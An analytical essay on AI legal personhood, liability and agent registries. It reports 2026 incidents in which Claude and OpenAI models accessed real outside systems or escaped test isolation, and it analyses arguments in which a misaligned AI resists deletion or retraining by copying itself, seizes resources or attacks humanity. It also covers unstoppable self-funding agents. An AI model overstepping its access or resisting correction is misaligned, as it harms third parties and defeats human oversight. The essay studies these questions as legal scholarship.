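Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, argues in her chapter *Legal Personhood and AI: AI Personhood on a Sliding Scale* (2024) that the more autonomous, aware or intentional an AI becomes, the fewer rights and obligations of its own it should have. Protecting developers from liability is therefore easiest to justify for systems with little autonomy, where it can encourage useful products at a modest risk, and hardest to justify for systems that even their developers may be unable to control.

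*Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a LessWrong post whose title misspells Banteka's name, illustrates the difference with two attacks on a power grid. In one, a model tells a user how to cause a blackout, and in the other, a more autonomous model causes one itself. If personhood grew with autonomy, the developer might have to pay for the first attack but not the second, and so would have a reason to release the more dangerous system. Banteka's scale reverses that incentive by reducing personhood as autonomy grows.

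Supporters of a shield would reply that developers have the least control over the most autonomous systems, so it is unfair to blame them for what those systems do. But developers decide whether to release a system and how much to test it first. Banteka has the better argument on this point, for the same reason that an owner should pay for a robot it can't control but could take off the road.

Banteka's scale does not settle who pays if the developer is bankrupt, dead or unknown, or if another AI built the system, a question raised in the LessWrong post. The post also suggests that an AI beyond anyone's control might take more risks if it knew that its developer would pay. The scale does not by itself stop an owner from dividing a fleet of simple robots among hundreds of entities, so even a shield for the least autonomous systems would need something like Zucca's rule on common control.

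The comparison with companies also overstates the need for a liability shield. *Property/Personhood and AI* (2024) argues that the usual case for separating a company's assets from its owners' does not apply to AI in the same way, and that doing so for AI could encourage recklessness. The firm that owns an AI can normally attract investors with its own limited liability, so an AI entity would only add a second layer of protection between those investors and the victim.

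### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament brought this debate to wide attention on 16 February 2017, when it adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider several ways of dealing with harm caused by robots. One was to eventually make the most advanced robots "electronic persons", which would themselves owe compensation for the harm they did. Others were compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, and the resolution suggested that makers and owners who contributed to the fund might receive limited liability.

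The resolution was not binding and did not commit Parliament to electronic persons. Even so, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in April 2018. The signatories, whose letter Turner also discusses, called legal personality for robots "inappropriate whatever the legal status model". They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and argued that companies were a poor model for robot personality because companies have humans behind them.

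The second objection is stronger than the first, which has weakened because AI agents can now do much that robots could not do in 2018. A more capable agent still does not automatically have money or a human who answers for it. A proposal with a compulsory fund and a responsible owner could meet much of this second objection, although it would then resemble insurance more than electronic personhood.

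In an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI, the European Parliament abandoned the idea of giving AI systems legal personality, calling it unnecessary. Pizzetti notes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* that the EU now treats even the most advanced AI systems as products with different levels of risk.

Europe had more trouble agreeing on an alternative. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that someone's fault had caused an AI to harm them. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, which Baeyaert attributes to a lack of consensus among member states and resistance from companies worried about innovation and lawsuits. Rejecting electronic persons kept humans and companies as the defendants, but some victims may still be unable to prove a case against them.

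### Who would pay for the 2026 testing incidents?

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic's earlier report from July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), names the partner as Irregular. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the incident with the most serious impact, according to the July report, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

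Nobody can sue Claude today, but an affected company could sue Anthropic, Irregular or both for negligence. It would have useful evidence, because Anthropic has acknowledged that careful checks of the internet connections and live monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed their records more thoroughly. Anthropic also said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but a court need not treat a statement about repairs as an admission of legal liability.

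Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September, which could matter in court. The July report called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had failed too. It found no evidence that they had goals beyond their assigned tasks, but they had tended to dismiss or misread signs that the systems were real and had recklessly carried on. Anthropic might argue that it could not have foreseen this, because testing before release had not revealed problems that severe. But it had already reported milder forms of both behaviours in its models, so a judge might well decide that the risk was foreseeable.

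A lawsuit could still fail. Many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which may be most of what a company suffers when someone enters its systems. Criminal charges look unlikely, because computer crime laws generally require somebody to have intended the unauthorised access, and there is no sign that anyone did. Victims also have to know that something happened, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the activity themselves. Even if the AI had its own fund, they would not have known to claim from it until someone told them.

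Other incidents that summer would have had different defendants. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a victim would probably sue the institute first. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unlike the institute, OpenAI could say that it had tried to isolate its models. The OpenAI case comes closest to the gap that supporters of AI liability describe, although strict liability for whoever runs such a test would also close that gap.

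Suppose instead that each Claude model were an entity with $1 million, liable without proof of fault. A company that lost $200,000 could sue the entity and leave Anthropic and Irregular to argue about the misunderstanding between themselves, which would be a real improvement for the victim. If the company lost $5 million, the statute would determine whether it could recover the other $4 million. It could pursue Anthropic and Irregular for that amount if they remained liable for their own carelessness, as owners would under Delaware's draft. If the entity's liability replaced theirs, the victim would lose the $4 million, and the two companies that failed to check the connection would owe nothing beyond the entity's $1 million.

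It would also be unclear how many entities there were. Four models took part across seven separate runs. In all four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the fictional target. If the law treated each run as a separate person, Anthropic could divide its liability by starting the model again. The repeated mistake is also a small example of the shared defect Zucca describes, though four runs of one faulty test are little evidence of how copies would behave in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because Claude would not be instructed to carry out a cyberattack. The released models also have safeguards that were switched off for the tests.

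A fine might have deterred some of the models more than others, because a penalty would do little to deter a model that reasons its way to the conclusion that its victims aren't real. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 continued even after changes that made it acknowledge a greater possibility of real harm, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

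Retraining may be more promising. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement, but it is cautious about how far the results apply outside simulations. It has also asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the original incidents, tightened its monitoring, and set new requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic's managers decide how much to spend on these measures, and they would have less financial reason to spend it if the money for damages came from a model's own account.

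## Would a legal identity make AI agents easier to trace?

Anthropic could identify which of its models had entered outside systems in 2026 because it had records of its own tests. Most victims of an AI agent would have no such records. They would have to find out which AI had harmed them and who it was working for before they could argue about who should pay.

Identifying an AI agent is harder than identifying a car or an employee, because an agent has no body and is easy to copy. A developer trains a model once and runs thousands of copies, each with its own instructions and memory. One copy can start others, pass part of a job to another company's model, and shut down when the job is done. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that nobody has a dependable way to pick out one agent among thousands with the same structure.

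*How to Count AIs* opens with an imaginary case set in 2030. Someone lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude launches 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7, and works with cheap agents that examine nearby networks. These agents run on Qwen, a freely available Chinese model. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

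### Thin and thick identity

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity ties an AI's act to the human behind it, so that a victim knows whom to sue. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with stable goals, so that the law can reward or punish it.

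Arbel, Salib and Goldstein want both because an owner can't check everything an agent does. If a Walmart employee attacks someone, the law punishes the employee, who could have prevented the attack by not committing it. Suing only Walmart would do much less to prevent such attacks. The three writers think the same holds for AI agents, conscious or not, as long as the agents pursue goals and change course when an action would have worse consequences for them.

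The penalty has to fall on the right agent, though. Suppose Betty breaks the law and her twin sister Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if the twins only care that one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can take them. The law should punish Betty alone if the twins are indifferent to each other, and both if they work as a team.

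The number of agents can differ from the number of software copies. Seventeen copies of Claude working toward the same result should count as one agent, but two copies competing for the same money should count as two.

### How an A-corp would work

Under the A-corp proposal, humans own a company, AIs manage it, and the company holds property. Suppose Mary sets one up to run her household errands and puts in $5,000. She must disclose that she owns it, and any sale of her stake takes effect only when it appears in a public record. The company gets a digital key, a secret code that proves a message came from the company, and Mary gives the key to an AI manager.

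The manager can then issue limited passes, called tokens, to helper AIs. One helper can view Mary's network settings but not change them, and another can spend up to $100. When the second helper orders a $60 router, the shop's computer checks its token against a public register and accepts the order. It would reject a $600 order. The shop doesn't need to know which model sent the order or whether the helper will still exist tomorrow.

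The signed order leaves a trail from the token to the key, then to the A-corp and to Mary. The company can't blame a rogue AI helper, because the law would not recognise any AI inside the company as separate from it.

This would work well for purchases and contracts, where the other side can insist on a signature. Break-ins and accidents would be harder to trace. An AI that breaks into a defence contractor's network has no reason to use its company's key, and under the proposal an act without the company's certificate is not legally the company's act. Investigators might still reach Mary through something the AI did sign, such as an order for computing power. But a statute would be safer if it also made an A-corp answerable for any AI running on computers it pays for.

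### Would the AIs sort themselves out?

For thick identity, Arbel, Salib and Goldstein rely on the AIs' self-interest. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gave an AI with different goals full access to these resources could lose them all, and no court would hear its complaint. Managers should therefore share broad powers only with AIs whose goals they trust.

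In one example, a copy of Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul holds the key, and a copy told to book one to Copenhagen asks for access. The Istanbul copy might let the other research cars to the airport, and give it more power later if it proved reliable. A-corps whose managers misjudge their helpers will run out of money. Over time, the surviving A-corps should be those whose AIs work toward the same goals. The law could then treat each A-corp as a single agent without anyone having to inspect the software.

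This is a prediction about an economy that doesn't exist yet. The article links to a simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal incentives change, which is some evidence that AIs respond to penalties, but not that groups of them would sort themselves into coherent companies. Competition would also reward unity more reliably than honesty. An A-corp whose AIs all share the goal of defrauding pensioners would be coherent, and it could do well until somebody caught it.

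If the AIs inside Mary's company collude in a fraud, a court can at least take the company's money, so they all lose. Collusion between companies is harder to deal with. Suppose the AIs in Mary's A-corp share goals with those in an A-corp owned by a stranger, Tom. Mary's company could do the dangerous work and keep its account nearly empty while Tom's kept the profits. *How to Count AIs* argues that registration and capital costs would discourage AIs from multiplying A-corps. Courts can also reverse some transfers that debtors make to cheat creditors. But a rule that adds together entities under common control, like the one Zucca recommends, could miss this pair because Mary and Tom have no connection.

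A copy of an AI could also leave the A-corp. According to the article, a runaway copy would probably struggle, because it would start with no money and sellers of computing power might prefer a customer they could sue. However, a seller paid in advance in cryptocurrency has much less need to sue, and a small model may need only one cheap rented computer.

The AIs might also lose the money. If a helper gets the key and empties the account, Mary loses her $5,000 and any victim goes unpaid. The company's collapse need not punish the helper, since the same model could start again in another A-corp.

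The article acknowledges in a footnote that an owner like Mary might also withdraw all the A-corp's assets as dividends, but suggests that owners of successful A-corps would instead let the AIs spend some on their own goals. The A-corp therefore gives the law influence over its AIs only to the extent that Mary leaves them assets to lose.

A bill in Argentina shows that tracing AI agents depends heavily on a registry. On 29 May 2026 the government asked Congress to create "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. Each would carry *Automatizada* in its name and pay from its own assets for harm its agents caused. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib object that the bill has no registry, no keys and no disclosure of who ultimately owns the company, so a victim might never learn which company to sue. They are right, but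 this is also a reason to doubt that personhood itself makes agents easier to trace, since the bill would make each company a legal person without ensuring that victims could identify it.

### Fitting the status to the problem

Leibo and colleagues would start with the problem and then choose the rights and duties that solve it. For example, a family might spend decades talking to an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages. The family might want the law to protect the AI from deletion, but the AI would not need to own property. An agent that trades with strangers has little need for that protection, but it does need a stable name, a way to receive court orders, and money that a court can take. Leibo and colleagues call this quality "addressability". Companies have it because they register a name and designate someone to receive legal papers.

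They also consider a simpler rule, under which every AI must have an identifiable owner or guardian, and find it insufficient. Owners might escape liability by arguing that they could not foresee what the AI would do. Some owners will also be impossible to find because they have died or are hiding behind shell companies. Strict liability would defeat the argument about foresight, but it wouldn't help anyone find a missing owner.

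### A parent company with a human in charge

Brensing proposes using two ordinary companies to keep a human in control. That person would control a holding company, which would own and direct an operating company. An AI would run the operating company from day to day and log its significant decisions. The holding company could veto the AI's actions or shut it down. Serious misconduct, such as a crime or work on weapons, would suspend the AI's authority and put the holding company in direct control. Brensing says a pilot using a Cyprus company is under development.

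Both companies would appear in existing company registers, which would make Mary easier to find. If she died, her heirs would normally inherit her shares, and with them the veto and the power to shut the AI down. The AI would not be a legal person, so the design would need no new type of entity.

Brensing promises human liability but makes the holding company ultimately liable. That company would normally shield Mary's own money from victims' claims, just as Mary Holdings would in the Delaware example. A personal guarantee from Mary would protect victims better.

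The operating company's rules would also commit half its net profits to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, partly for the "potential recognition of artificial entities". Brensing presents the structure as reversible, but the company would fund campaigns that could make AI personhood harder to reverse.

### What a plain register can do

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were not legal persons, but they were still traced to OpenAI. Cars are not legal persons either, and a number plate is usually enough to find the owner. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that if the law makes users or developers liable for their agents, it must also require a public link between each agent and an accountable human or business. Victims would then know where to send court papers, as they already do with companies.

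The law could also require businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, just as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. Regulators could then cut off a dangerous agent by revoking its registration. Hadfield calls this a form of off-switch, though it would stop only the agent's lawful trade, not the software itself.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed scheme from a workshop held that August. A registry would tie each agent to a responsible person or company and give it an identifier that doesn't reveal their name. A shop would see only the identifier, but the registry could disclose the name if the agent caused harm. A separate profile would list the models behind the agent and its permissions. The registry would have to keep track of agents that split, merge or copy themselves, including some that exist for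 only 20 milliseconds.

*How to Count AIs* suggests that A-corps could start with voluntary standards and no new legislation. That might suit a bank that wants to know its customers, but it would do little about a buyer of illegal goods who prefers not to know the seller's identity. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to ask for identification. The paper argues from such cases that the law will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory, but those cases support a compulsory plain register equally well.

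A register can also secure money for victims. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes three levels of registration. The lowest gives an agent an identifier, the middle one records its function and who is responsible for it, and the highest adds a surety bond, under which a third party guarantees payment. But as *Law at the Speed of AI* explains, the scheme would reward registration by giving the people who deploy agents a liability shield, as a new type of company can.

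Existing and planned registers cover much less. The EU's AI Act provides for a register of AI systems in certain high-risk uses, but this probably leaves out most agents, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act would have a federal agency identify standards for authentication between agents and online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

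Ordinary software design may achieve some of what a register would. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that it already restrains AI agents, in some ways perhaps better than the law restrains human agents. For example, an agent that wants to move money must send a request to a bank's server, and the bank can demand credentials or refuse. Such checks can prevent some harm, but victims of the remaining harm still need somebody to sue.

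Kolt (2026) calls for new legal and technical infrastructure to make agents visible and support liability. Brensing objects that visibility can't replace accountability when no human had a real part in the decision. But strict liability for the registered person would still give the victim someone to sue.

Hadfield thinks agents may eventually need to sue and be sued in their own names, because tracing every deal back to an individual is expensive. Companies became legal persons partly for this reason. This is a fair argument for personhood, but it concerns the cost of lawsuits and whose assets can be used to pay, rather than whether personhood makes agents easier to trace. Even if agents were legal persons, Hadfield would require them to be registered and to have assets or insurance to meet claims.

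### When nobody owns the agent

The designs differ most in what happens if Mary dies or disappears.

| Design | What the record names | New kind of legal person? | If Mary dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | The company, its key and Mary | Yes, the company | The AIs could keep running it until an heir takes over |
| Two-tier structure | Both companies | No | Her heirs inherit control of the holding company |
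| Plain register | The agent and Mary | No | The entry is out of date until someone replaces her or the registrar cancels it |
| Agent registered in its own right | The agent | Yes, the agent | The agent keeps its name, and a court can still seize its assets |

If Mary died, ownership of her software and digital wallet would normally pass to her heirs, or to the state if she had none. But her heirs might not know that the agent exists, or might not have the passwords. If registration lapsed each year unless a living person renewed it, banks and model suppliers would know to stop serving many agents left in this position.

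Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that people trust to settle a certain type of dispute and that keeps operating after its owner dies. The agent could hold a registered title, a right to operate in the economy that a court could seize if the agent caused harm. Suppliers of AI models would check the title before serving the agent. An agent that lost its title would resemble a medieval outlaw, because anyone who dealt with it would risk punishment.

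The case for giving an ownerless agent legal status is strongest here, because the agent has a business to protect and a reason to register. But a court could instead appoint someone to take over the agent as property, insure it and keep it running, which would solve most of the problem without making it a legal person.

The most worrying agents would have no reason to register. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that create their own keys inside protected hardware, so that nobody, including the person who launched the agent, can extract the keys or inspect it. These agents keep their earnings in their own wallets and spend them on the computing power that keeps them running. On Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, agents issue digital tokens to raise money and then create successors, and some have already died out. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) says that today's agents typically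 still depend on a human operator for computing power and tools, but describes self-supporting agents as a near-term possibility.

A register might have no entry for such an agent, or might name an heir who couldn't stop it. Legal personhood wouldn't help much either. A victim could sue the agent and win by default, but the court would have no way to take money from its wallet.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* says that no party involved, from the model suppliers to the computing networks, can stop an agent like this. That may be true of each party acting alone, since the agent could move to another machine. But a court could act against the machines, as it could with LoPucki's algorithmic entities, if it could find every copy of the agent and the machines' owners had to obey the court.

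## Would property and contract rights make a misaligned AI less dangerous?

If courts cannot reliably find and stop a dangerous AI, it would help if the AI had its own reasons to leave people alone. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law could create those reasons by letting advanced AIs own property, make contracts and sue. Under this proposal the AI itself would hold the rights, whereas an A-corp has a human owner. The aim is to protect humans, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or can suffer.

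The argument concerns misaligned AIs, meaning those that pursue goals people do not want them to pursue. The AI must also be able to predict how people will respond to it. Finally, it must be moderately powerful, because an owner can switch off a weak AI and an overwhelmingly strong one could ignore the law. Salib and Goldstein think a wide range of systems around human level will fall between these extremes.

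### Why both sides would attack

Suppose a company finds that its AI shares only 40% of the company's goals. A replacement that shared 80% would be worth much more, so the company wants to delete or retrain the old one. Either would prevent the AI from achieving its own goals, so it has a reason to resist, perhaps by copying itself to outside servers. The police and the government would take the company's side, so the AI has reason to treat everyone as an opponent. The company gets most of the benefit of shutting the AI down, but the public shares the risk that it retaliates.

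Salib and Goldstein simplify this into a game with two players, humans and AIs, who can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack means anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Because a limited attack invites retaliation, Salib and Goldstein assume each side would try to disable the other permanently. The numbers are payoffs, or how much each side gets of what it wants, with the AI's listed first.

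| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful.

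Only the order of the payoffs matters. That order reflects the assumptions that a surprise attack benefits the attacker, that war destroys resources, and that attacking is better than having to defend. Other assumptions would produce a different game. If attacking a peaceful opponent yielded only 2,500, for example, neither side would attack unless it feared that the other was about to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge such alternatives and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. It is therefore a good test of a remedy, but using it doesn't show that conflict is likely.

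### Why a right not to be harmed would do little

Threats of punishment would not deter an AI that already expects deletion, because it has nothing more to lose. A legislature might instead forbid companies from deleting or rewriting an AI without good cause, but still let them make it work for humans nearly all the time.

In the article's version of this game, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and the humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. This produces a kind of peace, but humans are safe only while they keep exploiting the AI. If they left it alone, it would do better to attack them and take 5,000.

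The peace is also fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000, so they need a total of more than 4,000. In the model, the total equals what a one-sided attack would yield, which is 5,000. If it were 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides, even though they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

The AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise. This right takes from the humans whatever it gives the AI, so they would be better off breaking their word as soon as they safely could. If the AI were growing stronger, they might attack while they still had the advantage. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such rights would not reliably reduce the danger on their own. Their example with 3,999 shows that a bare right can fail, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

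### How trade changes the game

A peace treaty between humans and the AI would not solve the problem, because if the AI broke it by destroying humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. Suppose a hospital offers an AI computing time, and the AI promises to design a vaccine in return. Without a contract, whichever side receives its half first does better by cheating. In the article's example, successful cheating yields 5 and honest trading yields 3. If the victim can sue, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep their promises.

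The AI would need property rights too, or its owner could take the computing time away. It would also need tort rights, which let someone sue over wrongful harm. Otherwise a customer could get better terms by threatening to smash the AI's servers. Finally, it would need some protection against shutdown, because an owner who could delete the AI at will could cancel any of its bargains.

A gain of 3 looks trivial beside the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein therefore arrive at a new matrix:

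| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The AI should now trade if it expects humans to trade, but it should still attack if it expects them to attack, because 1,000 is better than nothing. The rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it, since each side must also trust that the other wants peace. The article therefore recommends granting the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous. People could still make these AIs work for nothing, so paying them would show that the offer was sincere.

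In episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2025) asked Salib whether reputation could serve the same purpose without new laws, since people rarely sue over small purchases and a shop that cheats its customers soon loses them. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, especially in small communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. But an AI with an excellent reputation would still have no remedy if its owner emptied its digital wallet, because the money would legally belong to the owner.

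### The duties that come with the rights

An AI that owns property has something to lose, so the law could fine it in proportion to its offence. Salib and Goldstein would use such fines to stop AIs from becoming too powerful. They suggest forbidding an AI to improve its own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. It might also have to report how it uses its computing power, cooperate with monitoring, and share copies of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves.

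An AI that secretly made itself more capable might not have hurt anyone yet, so fines based on the damage done would be too low. The article proposes basing them on how far the offence helped the AI escape control. It also advises against giving AIs a right to privacy, to copy themselves freely or to improve themselves, and takes no firm view on whether they should vote.

Salib told Filan that much of the liability should fall on the AI itself, because its developer would no longer control it. He thought the developer should probably remain liable for careless training. That liability would avoid the worst problem with the liability shields discussed earlier, because the developer would still have a reason to make the system safe before releasing it.

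A new AI might have very little money, though. Salib suggested that the law could bar it from declaring bankruptcy and make it pay its victims from future earnings. That would work for an AI with a long career ahead, but Filan pointed out that newer models may soon take its customers. Filan also proposed making the AI buy insurance from its developer, which would give the developer a stake in its behaviour. Salib objected that an AI whose freedom depended on buying from one seller would have to accept almost any price.

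It is also unclear whether an AI should share the punishment when another AI it created commits a crime. Barnett (2024) raises this question in a post also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, though he expects humans to grant AIs these rights because both sides would gain so much. If the creator weren't punished, an AI could avoid its legal duties by creating another AI to break them.

Companies might not build AIs that could leave and work for themselves. Salib answered that an AI could owe its creator perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had earned a hundred times what they put in. Like any tax, this would make some trades not worth doing. He accepted that if the AI was already close to preferring an attack, the charge could make it prefer one.

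### What would humans sell?

At first, humans would have plenty to offer the AI, because they own the computers. Once the AI had bought enough computers, people would need something else to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if human work becomes worthless to AIs.

They think trade with humans could stay valuable even if AIs became better at every job, because of comparative advantage. Suppose Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI that wanted above all to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its scarce computing power to find primes.

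This works only if the AI is short of something that humans don't need. An AI short of advanced chips could pay people in food or medicine without giving up much that it needs. An AI short of electricity would compete with people for it, and the article accepts that such an AI would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The article suggests that a very capable AI might escape the shortage by inventing fusion power. That is possible, but people would have to survive until then.

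Filan raised two further problems. Comparative advantage guarantees that Betty can find work at some wage, but not that she can live on it. If her work saves the AI $5 a day, it won't pay her more than $5. Explaining to Betty which parts of a complicated server she may touch could also take the AI more effort than cleaning the server itself. Salib agreed that either problem could arise. He thought the argument works only if both sides think trade might continue indefinitely, so it must not be obvious that human work will become worthless. Filan replied that perhaps nobody should investigate the question, or at least that nobody should tell the AI the answer. He was partly joking, but the difficulty is real, because an AI capable of threatening humanity could presumably work out for itself whether it needed human workers.

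The example of Alice and Betty also leaves out cheap machines. Comparative advantage explains why a busy AI might not clean its own servers, but a simple robot with an ordinary chip might do the job for less than Betty needs to live on.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that if AIs rely on property law to protect their own wealth, they have a reason not to undermine it by robbing humans, because they might be the next victims. His argument doesn't depend on AIs needing human workers. In episode 48 of AXRP, he told Filan (2026) that this was where he differed from Salib and Goldstein, who imagine AIs still wanting to employ people.

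Assadi adapts Martin Niemöller's famous lines about failing to speak out while the Nazis came for other people, but the history behind those lines is less reassuring than their moral. Niemöller did not object to discrimination against Jews until the regime turned on Christians with recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. AIs might make the same mistake, or they might correctly judge that they could rob humans and stop there, since the line between humans and AIs is easy to draw. Assadi's argument is strongest if many AIs distrust one another. It is much weaker for a single dominant AI or a group that could coordinate well.

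### How much does the AI value the future?

The figure of 1,667 trades is calculated as if a trade many years from now were worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades needed. This is true only if the AI is patient enough. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance after every trade that trading will stop for good, the AI can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, and planning to trade for longer won't raise that to 5,000. For trade to be worth more than a certain gain of 5,000, the chance of its ending after each trade has to be below 1 in 1,667. If the AI makes one trade a day, that limit is equivalent to roughly a 20% chance of trade ending within a year.

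These numbers are only illustrative, and an AI that made thousands of trades a day would soon pass 5,000. But a real AI might well expect its opportunities to disappear quickly, because a better model could take its business or voters could cancel its rights. Salib suggested to Filan that humans might promise not to keep building more capable competitors, in return for the AI's promise not to improve itself rapidly. It would be hard to get every developer in the world to keep the humans' promise.

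The easier it is for voters to revoke an AI's rights, the less the AI can count on future trade, and the less reason it has to stay peaceful. But revocability is also a safeguard. Salib and Goldstein reassure readers that if AIs did something terrible, people would probably unite to take the rights back. A law might reduce this conflict by allowing revocation only after a court had found that the AI committed a serious offence. The AI could then protect its rights by behaving well, although it might still worry that the public would punish all AIs for what one of them did.

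The model also understates the payoff from trading for years and then attacking, because an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total regardless of how much it has already earned. The article's appendix gives a shorter example in which three trades are worth 4 each, for a total of 12, while an attack on a peaceful opponent yields 10. If an AI could keep the 8 it had earned from two trades, it could attack in the third round and finish with 18, more than it would get from trading in all three.

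A long history of profitable trade offers no protection by itself, because at each point a rational AI would compare what it could seize with what it could still earn. According to the article, trade can keep the peace only if it has no known end. If both sides knew when trade would end, the AI would plan to attack just before then, the humans would plan to attack slightly earlier, and so on, back to a war today.

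Trade also has little to offer AIs with certain goals. In the interview with Filan, Salib gave two examples, an AI that values human suffering and one that wants to be the world's only great power, a position two sides cannot share. He said that his scheme would still allow developers to test AIs for sadistic goals before release, but he was unsure what should happen to an AI that failed. He warned that if the result decided whether developers released the AI, switched it off or retrained it, the tests would be dangerous in the same way as the present law.

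### Would the courts work?

The model assumes that courts are neutral and effective, so they must be able to make an AI pay. That is plausible for an AI that keeps its money in a bank and runs in an ordinary data centre, but much less plausible for one that holds the only keys to its digital wallet. An AI that wants to benefit from contracts has a reason to keep some assets where a court can reach them, because customers will want security, though it could keep the rest elsewhere.

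The courts must also sometimes rule in the AI's favour. If a hospital accepted a vaccine design and then refused to provide the computing time it had promised in return, a judge would have to order it to hand valuable resources to a machine whose goals most people dislike. If judges or juries usually found a way to avoid giving such orders, AIs would learn that their contracts were worth little.

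Salib and Goldstein reject the objection that the law is irrelevant because powerful AIs and governments will do whatever suits them. They argue that "humanity" acts through many judges, police officers and company employees, who mostly follow the law. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract without legal authority, even if she thinks it would make the world safer. This is a good answer while AIs still depend on human institutions. Salib and Goldstein extend their confidence in such institutions much further in Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, an interview about a later paper. There they start from the hypothesis that free markets and democratic government may already provide most of the answers for governing the far future.

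### What happens as the AI grows stronger?

The 5,000 in the matrix is what an AI gets by attacking humans who aren't expecting it. Suppose this attack might fail, and that the AI gets 5,000 if it wins and nothing if it loses. An even chance of winning is then worth 2,500. Suppose also that the AI expects to make another 1,000 trades, worth 3,000. As long as humans are willing to trade, its choice looks like this:

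| AI's chance of winning | Expected payoff from attacking | Expected payoff from trading | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,500 | 3,000 | Trade |
| 50% | 2,500 | 3,000 | Trade |
| 60% | 3,000 | 3,000 | Indifferent |
| 80% | 4,000 | 3,000 | Attack |

Cooperation stops being the AI's best choice once its chance of winning passes 60%. This break-even chance is the value of the trade the AI expects divided by 5,000. It would be 30% for an AI that expected 500 more trades and 90% for one that expected 1,500. An AI that expected at least 1,667 more trades would prefer trade even if it was certain to win.

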